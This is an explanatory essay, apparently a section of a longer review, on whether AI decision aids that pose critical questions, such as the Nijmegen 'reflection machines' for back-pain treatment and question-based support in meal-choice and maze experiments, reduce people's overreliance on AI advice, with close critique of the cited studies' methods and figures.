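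If people do reason their way to a mistake, it could be hard to correct. According to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, attitudes that people form by thinking through arguments last longer and resist counterarguments better than attitudes based on cues such as the speaker's expertise. That would help when the advice is right, but a doctor who has wrongly reasoned her way to a diagnosis of gout might be slower to abandon it than one who had just trusted the AI.

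### How to tell whether reasoning got deeper

Accuracy is the most common measure of whether a question helped, but accuracy alone cannot show that people thought more deeply. They can catch flawed arguments by treating every question as a hint that something is wrong. Results on sound arguments would help rule this out, unless sound and flawed arguments came with differently worded questions, because readers could then learn to recognise the wording.

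Another approach is to choose test questions that require an inference. In the circulation experiment, pupils could answer some questions from a single sentence but had to work out the answers to others, such as why the pulmonary vein has no valve. On these harder questions, scores rose by 22.6 percentage points with prompts and 12.5 without. Chi and colleagues describe this advantage as even more dramatic, but the gap is about ten points, the same as on the whole test. It looks larger only because both groups improved less on the hard questions. The result shows that prompts helped pupils make inferences, but not that they helped more with inferences than with other questions.

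A similar test would work for the MIT task. After judging the argument about video games, participants could say what further evidence would make it convincing. They could also judge a new argument with the same flaw and no question attached. Someone who had only followed the question's hint should do poorly on both.

Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret. People may take longer because they are thinking about the argument or because they are rereading a confusing question. Yatani and colleagues, who want AI systems to encourage more thinking, draw on a theory that separates the mental effort of building understanding from the effort caused by poor presentation, and response time includes both. In the circulation experiment, unprompted pupils spent between 22 minutes and 2 hours 47 minutes on the same passage, a range that is unlikely to reflect a sevenfold difference in understanding.

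Recording what people say or write gives a more direct view of their reasoning. Chi and colleagues counted a remark as self-explanation only if it went beyond the text, so paraphrases were excluded. The four pupils who produced the most inferences, 87 each on average, all reached the correct picture of circulation, compared with one of four pupils who averaged 29. The first four also talked more in general, but inferences made up a larger share of what they said, so talkativeness was probably not the whole explanation. The groups are tiny, and pupils who explain more may differ in other ways. The method is also slow, with a second, finer round of coding taking another 200 hours for 14 pupils.

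Reporting a thought aloud as it occurs may leave the thought largely unchanged, but explaining it usually adds something new. If researchers ask everyone to explain their reasoning so that they can measure it, they also give the comparison group the treatment, and so would tend to underestimate the effect of an AI system's questions.

Macqueen, like Petty and colleagues, avoided this by having participants list their thoughts afterwards. His students had two and a half minutes to write down what they had thought during the editorial, and he sorted their thoughts into those for the message, against it or neutral. The technique is fairly reliable, though people's lists vary more between occasions than their answers on rating scales do. It also depends on memory, and people may list reasons they thought of only when asked to write some down.

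A longer list of thoughts is not necessarily a better one, either. Six rhetorical questions nearly doubled the number of relevant thoughts in Macqueen's experiment, but almost all of the increase came from objections, which rose from 0.40 to 1.20 per student. Petty and colleagues had designed the arguments to be strong. The students may have found real weaknesses in them, or they may have been tired of a speaker who kept asking "Isn't it clear...?" To tell which, researchers would have to judge whether the objections were any good as well as count them.

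The easiest way to measure how hard people thought is to ask them. In June 2025, Fischer and Schraffenberger proposed a questionnaire for this in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, arguing that current evaluations concentrate on the final decision and neglect how the person reached it. Researchers can also estimate mental effort from brain activity or pupil size, but many teams lack the equipment and expertise. Fischer and Schraffenberger found only one existing questionnaire close to what they wanted, but it had not been validated, and they thought it concentrated too heavily on the AI's suggestion.

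Fischer and Schraffenberger adapted items from seven scales, mostly from education and healthcare. People would rate their agreement with statements about a decision-support system (DSS), such as "The DSS helped me to evaluate the recommendation". Other items cover whether people compared options, understood the risks and felt in control of the decision. The researchers have not yet settled on a final set of items or tested whether people's answers match what they do.

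Measuring this has some difficulties. Fischer and Schraffenberger acknowledge that confidence, one of the qualities they would measure, can come from a failure to think. They also prefer items about what the system helped people do over items about what people did. People who worked without a system could not answer such items, so they could not be used in the no-feedback condition of an experiment like MIT's. Respondents may also say a system made them reflect just because it asked them questions, since questions are supposed to prompt reflection.

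VanLehn and colleagues' finding about self-assessment suggests a further problem with asking people to rate their own reasoning. If explaining things to oneself makes people better judges of their own understanding, those who thought hardest may also be the most aware of what they missed, and could rate themselves lower than people who barely thought at all. A questionnaire might then show no benefit from questions, or even harm, when reasoning had improved. Before relying on such a questionnaire, researchers need to check it against evidence other than self-ratings, such as the inferences people draw and how well they handle new arguments.

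## The case for questions that challenge a decision before it is final

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands propose a "reflection machine" for doctors who use a computer's recommendations to choose treatments. The doctor would still see the recommendation, but this second system would ask her questions about her choice before she makes it. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea using the treatment of chronic low back pain.

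Clinicians in Nijmegen use a decision aid for back pain. Patients fill in questionnaires, and formulas derived from earlier patients' results estimate each patient's chance of doing well with surgery, with a combined physical and psychological programme, or with no specialist treatment. In an illustrative case, a 40-year-old man has had back pain for over a year. The aid estimates that he has a 28% chance of benefiting from surgery, so the surgeon sends him to the programme, but his pain persists. A physiotherapist there eventually suspects spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the canal that holds the spinal nerves. A scan confirms it, and surgery relieves all his symptoms.

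The patient had shown signs of stenosis from the start. His pain spread to both legs after 500 metres of walking and eased with rest, and he tended to lean forward. Haselager and colleagues think the low estimate made the surgeon less alert to these signs, and that a reflection machine could have raised the possibility of stenosis before the surgeon chose a treatment.

### The argument from human oversight

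The argument begins with European law. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to override the output and remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. Both rules depend on a person actually checking what the system recommends.

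The next premise is that people can be present without checking anything. They get tired and bored, and over a long day they may approve recommendations by habit while remaining responsible for the results. *Falsification machines in medical decision making* (van Eerdt, 2021), a Nijmegen thesis that uses an earlier name for reflection machines, relies mainly on a 1999 experiment with doctors. A diagnostic aid raised the share of correct diagnoses from 39.5% to 45.4%. Doctors replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one in 12% of cases, but a right one with a wrong one in 6%. The reflection machine is meant to reduce the harmful changes while keeping the helpful ones.

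The Nijmegen researchers also argue that explanations are the wrong remedy. In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025), they point out that an explanation describes how the system reached its output, but a doctor may need help with other parts of the decision, such as whether the record is complete, what the patient wants or what else could be wrong.

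The last and weakest premise is that questions make people reflect and that reflection improves decisions. Fischer and colleagues cite studies in which reflection improved diagnoses, but their evidence on questioning comes mainly from education, where questioning improved students' critical thinking. They leave it to future research to test whether questions shown beside a decision aid do the same for professionals.

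If every premise holds, a well-timed question could make nominal oversight real. Haselager and colleagues conclude that a reflection machine would go further towards meeting the EU's ethical requirement of human oversight. But Article 14 does not mention questions, and a hospital might try to comply by training staff or adding an on-screen warning. The law gives designers a reason to look for something like a reflection machine, but experiments are needed to show whether one improves oversight.

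*Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning* (Fischer et al., 2026), a conference poster from the group, emphasizes how people reach a decision rather than the usual focus on accurate outcomes. On this view, a question could be worthwhile even if it left accuracy unchanged, because a doctor who has weighed the alternatives can explain her choice to the patient and answer for it later. Patients may well value that, though few would accept worse treatment in exchange. Haselager and colleagues accept that a reflection machine must also be tested on accuracy, speed and patient well-being.

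Haselager and colleagues also raise a difficulty about responsibility. A reflection machine involves its designers in the decision. If its question leads a surgeon to abandon the right operation, it may be unclear who is to blame, which is the problem the machine was supposed to solve. They therefore want the machine to stay simple enough for doctors to understand how it works.

### From patient data to a question

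The group's first proof of concept, published in 2022, used multiple-choice cases from medicine and criminal law. In one, a patient had lost weight without trying, and the possible causes were colon cancer, depression, an overactive thyroid and type 2 diabetes. The user would read the case, see a recommendation and choose an answer. The machine would show one question, and the user could then change the answer.

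To find a question, the program used a table that linked each diagnosis to symptoms. A positive number meant that the symptom went with the diagnosis, a negative number that it did not, and zero that the relationship was unknown. The program compared the values for the chosen diagnosis, a, with a second set of values, b, which came from either a rival diagnosis or the patient's record:

similarity = 1 − (1/2n) × Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|

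The sum covers the n symptoms whose relationship to the chosen diagnosis is known. In an invented example, a doctor diagnoses flu, for which the table gives fever 0.8 and aching muscles 0.6. The patient's record shows aching muscles (0.6) but no fever (−0.8). The gaps are 1.6 for fever and 0 for aching muscles, so the similarity is 1 − 1.6/4 = 0.6. Because only fever differs, the program would ask whether the doctor had considered that the patient has no fever.

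The check's usefulness depends heavily on what it compares the doctor's answer with. One version used the decision aid's recommendation. Overreliance can occur only when the doctor has accepted that recommendation, but then the two were identical and the check found nothing to ask about. Another version was supposed to use an independent diagnosis, but the prototype couldn't produce one and used the aid's recommendation again. Of these comparisons, only the one with the patient's record could raise a specific objection after a doctor had accepted bad advice, though the program could still fall back on a plain "Are you sure?"

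The 2022 evaluation tested the program but did not measure its effect on users. The researchers assigned random strengths to the links between symptoms and diagnoses, and repeated this 50 times. They showed that a small table is enough to generate varied questions, but not that the questions were good.

Haselager and colleagues propose a more ambitious version that would look for the weakest evidence for the doctor's choice, the strongest evidence for an alternative, and any missing test that could change the decision. For the man with back pain, a good question might point to the leg pain that eased with rest or to the scan that nobody had ordered. But the machine could ask about the leg pain only if someone had recorded it and the machine's data linked it to stenosis. Haselager and colleagues say that decision aids handle unusual cases badly because there is little data on them. A reflection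 machine built from the same data would handle those cases badly too.

The 2025 taxonomy helps designers decide what to ask about. Fischer and colleagues started with Socratic questions that teachers use to probe students' assumptions, evidence and conclusions. They combined these with a bank of more than 50 questions that users commonly ask about AI systems, such as "Why was this prediction given?" Designers normally use the bank to choose an explanation that answers the user's question. Fischer and colleagues instead turned information from an explanation into a question for the user. Their taxonomy has ten types of question, shown here with examples adapted to a doctor's decision.

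| What the question is about | Example |
|---|---|
| Case information | When was the earlier operation, and on which part of the spine? |
| Relevance of data | Does the patient's salary matter here? |
| Dataset | Does the model ignore something important, such as body weight? |
| Causal structure | Does this diagnosis follow from that symptom? |
| Alternatives | Could a different condition explain the same findings? |
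| The doctor's assumptions | What are you taking for granted? |
| Patient's preferences | Would the patient rather avoid a long hospital stay? |
| Consequences | How did similar patients fare after this treatment? |
| Possible changes | Could the patient stop smoking before surgery? |
| Model behaviour | Would you choose the same treatment if the patient were five years older? |

The MIT experiment used only one of these types, questions about causal structure. Several of the other types are about information that no AI system has. A system can present these questions without knowing the answers, so they are useful for prompting a conversation with the patient but less useful for catching a particular error.

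An orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher reviewed the taxonomy and found no obvious gaps. Both were already collaborating with the group, so their approval is weak evidence. They thought questions could stop doctors from treating a patient the same way as the previous few, but warned that the questions should help rather than irritate. The surgeon suggested briefly explaining why each question was worth considering.

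By March 2026 the group had built a new prototype based on the back pain aid. *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes the prototype, which can show five questions beneath the treatment predictions. The questions are about the patient's age, the date and place of earlier surgery, the clinician's confidence, whether the prediction changed the clinician's initial judgement, and whether the patient's situation could change.

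The question about the patient's situation shows how the prototype gets from a piece of data to a question:

1. The record says that the patient does not expect to recover. The aid predicts a 23.40% chance that surgery will succeed.
2. The clinician selects surgery from a menu and asks what would make success more likely.
3. The program recalculates the prediction for other combinations of patient data and looks for the smallest change with the largest effect.
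4. It finds that changing the patient's expectation from "no" to "yes" would raise the prediction to 46.32%.
5. It asks whether it is possible to change the patient's expectation, and states that doing so would add 22.92 percentage points.

A clinician might respond by offering therapy first and considering surgery later. But the calculation shows only how the model's prediction would change. Patients who expect to recover may do better because their problems are milder. If so, encouraging a pessimistic patient would not double the chance of success. The question can prompt the clinician to think about the patient's outlook, but the figure beside it could lead to a new kind of overreliance.

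Most of the prototype's questions come with a stated reason, such as a note that earlier operations reduce the effect of surgery by 15% to 25%. Including reasons follows the surgeon's advice and gives clinicians facts they might lack. However, a trial of the prototype would test questions and declarative explanations together, so it could not show which had helped.

The researchers wrote those five questions in advance. To make the method more flexible, they now also generate questions with a language model. They apply LIME, a technique that estimates how much each piece of data counted for or against a prediction. They then give the language model the prediction and these estimates, and instruct it to write a short question. One generated question was why the clinician would favour conservative care despite the patient's low expectations, earlier surgery and neuromuscular conditions.

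That question shows the clinician the opposing evidence but asks for a defence of the choice. A clinician could respond by collecting reasons for a decision already made, as they could when asked which symptoms point to gout. "What would make you choose something else?" would use the same evidence but be harder to answer with reasons for the original choice.

In 2025 Fischer and colleagues advised against using language models for this purpose, because the questions could be irrelevant or unreliable. Their own results partly confirm this concern, as a few of the generated questions mentioned variables that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. The 2026 overview suggests letting the model consult reliable medical information before it writes. A simple filter could also reject any question about a variable missing from the record, though it would not detect a misleading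 question about variables that are in the record.

### Questions from argument schemes

The Nijmegen method depends on structured data and a model whose predictions researchers can probe. Fischer and colleagues say it is still unclear how to generate relevant questions for more open-ended uses of AI, such as asking a chatbot for advice. Another approach, from argumentation theory, starts from the kind of argument someone is making.

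An argument scheme is a template for a common type of everyday reasoning. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued many of them and attached critical questions to each. In an argument from expert opinion, for example, someone says a claim is probably true because an expert in the subject asserts it. The critical questions are whether the person is an expert in that subject, what exactly they said, whether they are trustworthy, what evidence they have, and whether other experts agree. The argument gives a reason to accept the claim for now, but no longer does so if one of these questions has no good answer.

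Someone who follows an AI system's recommendation often relies on a similar argument, with the system in the expert's place. A doctor could therefore ask whether the system performs well for this kind of patient, or whether colleagues would agree with it. The Mill Road argument about speed cameras fits a different scheme, the argument from correlation to cause. One critical question for this scheme is whether a third factor could explain both events or, more loosely, the change attributed to the supposed cause. A town-wide fall in burglaries would be such a factor.

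Unlike AI-framed questioning, this approach requires the system only to recognise the type of argument. As with Fazio's prompt about headlines, the same questions can accompany both sound and unsound arguments, so many of them will be irrelevant. A reader who has just seen a careful experiment comparing towns with and without cameras gains little from being asked about third factors. If the system misidentifies the type of argument, its questions will be about the wrong thing.

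Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) used argumentation theory to design *Iffy-Or-Not*, a browser extension for people reading comments and other texts online. It highlights passages that appear fallacious, suggests searches for checking them, and offers deeper questions to think about or discuss with others. Because the highlighting already marks a passage as suspect, the tool combines critical questions with a warning.

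In a study with 18 users, the tool encouraged people to pay closer attention to what they read. Participants found that its suggested searches were as good as or better than their own, and that its questions broadened their perspectives. But some did not want to use it, because it did not fit what they wanted from the text or how they liked to think. Someone looking for a quick restaurant tip, for instance, has little use for a question about the commenter's reasoning.

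Lim and colleagues also discuss how the tool could backfire. One plausible risk is that readers will assume an unhighlighted passage is sound and examine it less carefully than they would have without the tool. A study of 18 people can reveal such problems, but not how common they are or whether readers end up with more accurate beliefs.

### What students and clinicians made of the questions

The earliest experiments on reflection machines were student projects in Nijmegen in 2021. In van Eerdt's study, participants worked through two medical and two legal cases online, each with a randomly chosen recommendation. In one medical and one legal case, after answering, participants also received a prewritten question challenging their choice. They then rated how independently and consciously they had made the decision, and how responsible they felt for it. Van Eerdt combined these ratings into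 a score from 1 to 7 for sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's actions.

Of the 42 people who opened the questionnaire, 20 finished it, including eight medical students and 12 other students. Van Eerdt expected questions to increase the medical students' sense of agency more, because of their expertise. Instead, their scores with questions were 0.06 points lower in the medical case and 0.48 points lower in the legal case. The other students scored higher with questions in both cases. Their reported gain in the medical case was 0.49 points, but the component scores in the thesis imply a gain of only 0.23.

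Van Eerdt states that nothing can be concluded from so few people. Everyone also received the questions on the same two cases, so any difference could have come from the cases rather than the questions. More participants would not have solved this problem. The cases also had no correct answers, so the experiment could not show whether questions improved decisions. Participants changed their answers only three times in 40 opportunities, and no medical student did so.

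Another thesis from 2021, *The Effects of Falsification Machines on the Quality of Clinical Decision-Making*, compared medical students using a decision aid with either challenging questions or questions irrelevant to the case. This comparison is more informative because both kinds of question interrupt the user, so a difference between them would suggest that the content matters. The students seemed to prefer the challenging questions and to feel more in control with them, and the questions may have affected their final decisions, but the sample was again small. *Falsification Machines and Meaningful Human Control* (Van der Drift, 2021) also found only a trend towards greater human control.

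Professionals were less enthusiastic about the newer prototype. The researchers showed it to six clinical spine experts who were familiar with the original decision aid, and interviewed them. The experts generally thought the questions would not help them much to reflect on their decisions. Some questions were about things they always checked, such as earlier surgery, and others were about things they thought less important, such as the patient's age.

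The clinicians did see other uses. Questions could remind them to check something at the end of a long day, start a conversation with the patient, or draw attention to treatments other than the one with the best prediction. The questions could also teach less experienced colleagues how the aid works. For example, the aid lowers its prediction for surgery if the patient has had any previous operation, even one from 20 years ago that a clinician may regard as negligible. A novice who didn't know this might accept the low prediction without questioning it.

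Fischer and colleagues drew five requirements from the interviews. Questions should fit the context, come at the right time, be answerable and lead to some action, not demand too much, and address factors outside the clinician's standard reasoning. The last requirement is hard to reconcile with the prototype, which builds most of its questions from the data in the decision aid. Designers included those data because clinicians already considered them relevant. The question that would have helped the man with stenosis came from a physiotherapist who thought of something the aid had not covered.

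The questions may still be useful despite the clinicians' scepticism. People who rely too much on a decision aid may not know it, so they are poor judges of whether they need help. The interviews also did not measure reflection; Fischer and colleagues were still developing their questionnaire on cognitive engagement and did not use it. But even if the six experts are wrong, their doubts are a practical problem, because a hospital cannot easily make busy clinicians think about questions they consider pointless.

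In its 2026 poster, the group identifies time pressure as the main constraint and warns that people may abandon the tool if its questions are repetitive or don't provoke thought. The researchers hope to adapt questions to each clinician's experience and way of making decisions. They were also planning another study but were still looking for a suitable task. Five years after the first student experiments, the group had not yet shown that a reflection machine reduces overreliance.

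### When disagreement prompts reflection

Doctors sometimes reflect on AI advice without anyone asking them to. In *How AI-Based Systems Can Induce Reflections*, Abdel-Karim, Pfeuffer and colleagues (2023) studied physicians who diagnosed X-rays with the help of a machine learning system, analysing what they said as they worked, their performance and their survey answers. Physicians who perceived a conflict with the system tended to think more critically and reflect more deeply than those who perceived agreement.

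*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found hints of the same effect in treatment decisions for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Seven of the 158 participants who left written comments said the AI had made them think harder about the patient or re-evaluate the case. Five of the seven had seen a single recommended treatment. One said it felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The interfaces that presented several options seemed to draw attention away from the patient, perhaps because they took more effort to interpret.

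These findings support the Nijmegen argument that a challenge makes doctors think, but they also show that an ordinary recommendation can provide the challenge when it contradicts the doctor's own view. Reflecting after a disagreement can also do harm, since a doctor who was right may persuade herself to accept the system's mistake. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) studied 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians who received both correct and incorrect AI advice. It traced many wrong diagnoses to failures in how physicians monitored and controlled their own reasoning, so thinking harder about a case may not help a doctor who misjudges how reliable her reasoning is.

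If disagreement between the doctor and the decision aid already prompts reflection, a reflection machine can help most when the two agree, because nothing else then suggests a problem and a shared mistake can go unnoticed. This favours questions based on the patient's record or an independent diagnosis over questions that depend on a difference between the doctor's answer and the aid's.

However, doctors are usually right to agree with a decision aid. Suppose the aid is right 90% of the time, and doctors accept 95% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. In 100 decisions they would accept about 86 right recommendations and six wrong ones, so if every acceptance prompted a question, only about one question in 15 would follow a mistake. Haselager and colleagues suggest that a reflection machine could also take account of how long the doctor spent on the decision. It could then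 ask questions only when the doctor accepted a recommendation quickly, although an experienced doctor may be quick because the case is easy.

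## The case that questions cost more than they return

In the earlier example of a doctor who gets a question after every recommendation she accepts, only about one question in 15 follows a mistake. If she spends 30 seconds on each question, she spends seven and a half minutes for every chance to correct an error. If she corrects half of those errors, each correction takes 15 minutes, and she may also abandon some right answers.

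A sceptic's second objection is that people ask an AI system for advice because a task is slow or beyond them, and a question gives part of that task back. More time would not solve this. People who can easily answer the question might have checked the advice anyway, and those who don't know enough to answer it gain little from thinking longer. The question mainly helps people who could answer it but would not have thought to ask it. The MIT participants probably belonged to this group.

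### Why people accept advice without checking it

The sceptical view draws support from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that overreliance is a choice, though not always a conscious one. People compare the effort of checking advice with what they expect to gain, and accept the advice unchecked when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. In simplified form, checking pays when

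q × d × v > c

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that checking turns a wrong answer into a right one, v is the value of a right answer, and c is the cost of the effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five experiments with 731 crowd workers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

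The highlighted path made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the largest ones (50 by 50 squares). Solving a maze that size takes a long time, much longer than following a coloured line. Another group received the same path as written directions beside the maze, such as "left, up, right". On both medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted path and did no better than people who had no explanation.

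That last result is the most awkward one for supporters of questions. The written path contained the same information as the highlighted path, but it took more work to use, and the benefit disappeared. Framing an explanation as a question also makes the same reasons take more work to use. But matching a list of directions to a maze is tedious and teaches nothing, whereas answering a good question means drawing the inference that exposes the mistake.

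In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. The formula explains the difference. If the advice is wrong a fifth of the time and checking fixes 80% of the mistakes, checking is worth 8 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.16 cents at the lower. At the basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, 8 cents would buy about 24 seconds of a participant's time, and 0.16 cents about half a second. Some participants also checked because they enjoyed the mazes.

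In earlier experiments, explanations had failed to reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews Bansal and colleagues used were so easy to judge that explanations saved no effort, and that the arguments accompanying the law school questions were too hard to follow. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and their own maze tasks were unusually favourable to explanations. A wrong answer in a maze comes with a visible flaw in the reasoning, whereas the reasons given for a wrong diagnosis can all be true but leave something out.

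### What this predicts for questions

A question may make people more likely to notice a mistake in the AI's advice, because they have to produce an answer instead of just accepting a statement. It also takes more effort, because they have to do the last step of the reasoning themselves. Supporters and sceptics disagree about which effect is larger, and the answer depends on the person. Someone who lacks the knowledge to answer the question has to make more effort but is no more likely to notice a mistake.

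If the question is optional, accepting the advice is as easy as before, so busy people will probably ignore the question. A required question makes accepting the advice slower. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the effects of cognitive forcing this way, arguing that it makes simply relying on the AI harder. But a yes-or-no question adds very little effort, since people can type "no" with as little thought as they give to clicking "accept".

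The account is compatible with the MIT result because the questions in that study were short, the statement contained everything participants needed to answer them, and participants had no verdict to accept instead. It predicts problems when questions are long, answers depend on outside knowledge, and a recommendation is already on the screen.

The fifth maze experiment offers a direct way to measure how burdensome people find questions. Participants chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for a reward of 100 credits, and a maze that added an explanation, for a smaller reward. The researchers adjusted the smaller reward after each choice until people were equally willing to take either option. People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one. The same procedure could show how many credits people would give up to receive an AI system's question,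 or to avoid it.

### Questions about meals for people with diabetes

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested questions under almost exactly the conditions in which the cost-benefit account predicts problems. They showed 108 crowd workers with no medical expertise in diabetes pairs of meal photos and asked which meal would keep blood sugar steadier in someone with type 2 diabetes. Each participant judged 20 pairs, answering three times per pair: first alone, then after seeing the AI's recommendation, and finally after receiving one of six kinds of support.

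Six groups of 18 people each received a different kind of support. One group read a stated explanation, and another saw pictures with the foods labelled. A third saw confidence scores for the AI and for themselves, and a fourth had to enter such scores. The fifth received questions, and the sixth saw a chart comparing their past accuracy with the AI's.

Participants had plenty of room to improve. Based on the counts in the paper, they were right 65% of the time alone and 68% after seeing the AI's recommendation, while the AI was right 77.5% of the time. On the pairs the AI got wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 42% to 26% after they saw its choice.

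Questions did not significantly raise accuracy (p = 0.302). Chen and colleagues give no average accuracy for the question group, so it is unclear whether accuracy rose slightly, fell or stayed the same. They also describe the result inconsistently. In the abstract they write that questions may have reduced performance, but in the discussion they refer to improved accuracy. They report in one passage that questions made people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and in a later passage they report the reverse.

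The sample was too small to settle the matter. The researchers chose 18 people per group because that was enough to detect a correlation of 0.60, a large effect by the usual standards in psychology, so they could easily have missed a smaller but still useful gain. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the stated explanations or the labelled pictures raised accuracy, so it cannot show whether telling people the reasons worked better than asking them questions.

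#### The measures of effort and engagement

Chen and colleagues suggest that the questions overloaded people. They scored each kind of support for "information load", and questions scored highest, at 1.965, compared with 1.520 for the stated explanation and 0.602 for the confidence scores. But they calculated the load from quantities such as the length of the text, not from anything participants reported. The scale is logarithmic (the confidence chart had four bars, and 0.602 is the base-10 logarithm of four), so the questions were nearly three times as long as the explanation. The scores are therefore stronger evidence against long questions, or several at once, than against questions in general.

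The researchers asked participants how mentally demanding the task was, which could have tested the idea of overload, but they combined the answers with ratings of how consistent the AI seemed. Unless they reversed one of the scales, which they don't mention doing, a person who found the task demanding and the AI inconsistent could get the same combined score as one who found the task easy and the AI consistent. The combined scores did not differ significantly among the six groups.

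The paper also reports a borderline increase in engagement with questions (p = 0.058), but the underlying figure fell from 0.092 in the second phase to 0.044 in the third. This figure appears to be the share of answers that people changed, because the second-phase figures for the six groups, converted into counts, add up to 375 changed answers, which matches the paper's table of how people responded to the recommendation. In the question group, people had changed 33 of their 360 answers after seeing the recommendation, and 16 answers still differed from the originals after the questions.

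On that reading, people took back at least 17 of the changes that the AI's advice had prompted. They may have reconsidered and corrected themselves, or stubbornly returned to their first guess. Accuracy figures for the group would help distinguish the two. Either way, a fall in changed answers is poor evidence of deeper engagement, and the same fall occurred in all four groups for which the paper reports a significant increase.

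The group that later saw the performance chart changed 164 answers in the second phase, compared with 26 to 66 in the other groups, although the second phase was supposed to be the same for everyone. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. That group also accounts for much of the apparent overreliance in the whole experiment, so the overall figures deserve some caution too.

#### The trust ratings

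Sceptics might argue that questions at least annoyed people or made them trust the AI less. The paper's abstract supports this, but the ratings, all on a scale from 1 to 7, differ between its tables and its running text.

| Rating by the question group | In the paper's tables | In its running text |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, before and after | 5.67 to 5.28, not significant (p = 0.100) | Significant fall (p = 0.032) |
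| Ease and usefulness | 5.32, significantly above the chart group | 3.85, significantly below the chart group |
| Trust and comfort | 5.24, significantly above the chart group | Significantly below the stated-explanation and chart groups |

The discrepancies arise because the figures the text reports for the question group appear under the chart group in the tables, and the published paper does not show which is correct. If the tables are right, people found questions about as easy and useful as stated explanations, which scored 5.20. If the text is right, questions were the least popular kind of support in the experiment.

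Even a clear fall in trust would be hard to interpret. Before the experiment, participants rated the AI tools they already used, such as ChatGPT. Afterwards they rated the meal adviser. A lower second score could mean that questions reduced their trust, or just that they preferred ChatGPT.

The comments are more informative. One participant complained that the AI "kept saying that there was pizza on the plate" when there was none. Another, seeing the same kind of mistake, wanted to choose the other meal. In these cases the questions showed that the AI had misread the photograph, so it was reasonable to lose some trust in it. But an AI can mistake a flatbread for pizza and still recommend the right meal, so choosing the other meal because of that mistake could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

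#### Whether participants could answer the questions

The wording of the questions may explain the result better than their length does. Chen and colleagues had a language model write questions about how the parts of each meal would control, affect or raise blood sugar. One might be, "How would the rice in Meal 1 raise blood sugar?" Such a question can remind people of what they already know about carbohydrates, but it offers very little to people who don't know about them. From the stated explanation, people could learn that one meal had fewer carbohydrates and that this mattered.

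The published instructions for writing the questions describe the meals but not the AI's recommendation or its reasons. These questions did not point to anything that might be wrong with the advice, whereas the MIT questions pointed to the weak step in an argument.

The scoring rule made the task harder still. A meal counted as balanced if protein supplied 20% to 32% of its calories and fat supplied 20% to 35%. If only one meal was balanced, that was the right answer. Otherwise the right answer was the meal with the smaller share of calories from carbohydrates. Take two invented meals of 500 calories each:

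| | Carbohydrate | Protein (share of calories) | Fat (share of calories) | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal A | 61 g | 24% | 27% | Yes |
| Meal B | 35 g | 36% | 36% | No |

The rule selects Meal A. A participant who had thought hard about which meal would raise blood sugar more could sensibly have chosen Meal B, and the researchers would have marked that answer wrong. How often this happened depends on the photographs, but in such cases a question that made people think about blood sugar would have lowered their scores.

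The questions also came late, in the third phase, after participants had answered twice and seen the AI's recommendation. One participant, who had to enter confidence scores at that point, had already made up their mind "by the third phase". The experiment is a fair test of adding questions to advice that people have already considered. It is much weaker evidence about asking a question in place of an answer, as the MIT system did.

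### Whether people will put up with being questioned

A question that works in an experiment is useless if people avoid it in ordinary life. Most users can close the window, whereas crowd workers have to look at whatever the researchers show them.

Some students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, on a course taught by the education researcher Lixiang Yan, were reluctant to use AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning and compare answers. Using these tools took longer, and the students preferred ChatGPT, which would just give them the answer. 张 (2026) reports this in *AI会削弱学生批判性思维？* ("Will AI weaken students' critical thinking?"), which summarises a *Nature* article for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

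The newspaper gives no numbers, so the students may have been a small minority. Their behaviour is still what the cost-benefit account would predict. Questions can make it take more effort to rely on one tool, but not on another that is open in the next tab. Some users of the browser extension that flagged suspect passages were also reluctant, and the spine clinicians who saw the Nijmegen prototype were sceptical.

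Low uptake can greatly reduce a large benefit. If a questioning tutor raised the scores of students who used it by ten points, but only three in ten used it, the class average would rise by three points. The real gain could be smaller, because the students most willing to explain their reasoning to a machine may be those who would have thought about the problem anyway. A university can require the tool in class, and a hospital can build questions into its records system, but neither can make people answer carefully.

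### Disliking a question and benefiting from it

The best reply to this evidence is that people are poor judges of what helps them. Tania Lombrozo, a Princeton psychologist quoted by 张, points out that methods that feel laborious, such as summarising from memory, usually lead to better understanding than passive reading or asking an AI. Students who avoid these methods because they take longer therefore tend to learn less. Rosen (2026), in *Is AI making us dumber?*, likewise reports that AI can weaken learning when it replaces effort, and that tools that guide people instead of answering may help them keep their skills.

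There is some evidence of the same pattern in decisions. Buçinca and colleagues tested several kinds of cognitive forcing in 2021. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. If questions work the same way, satisfaction scores are not a reliable guide to whether they help.

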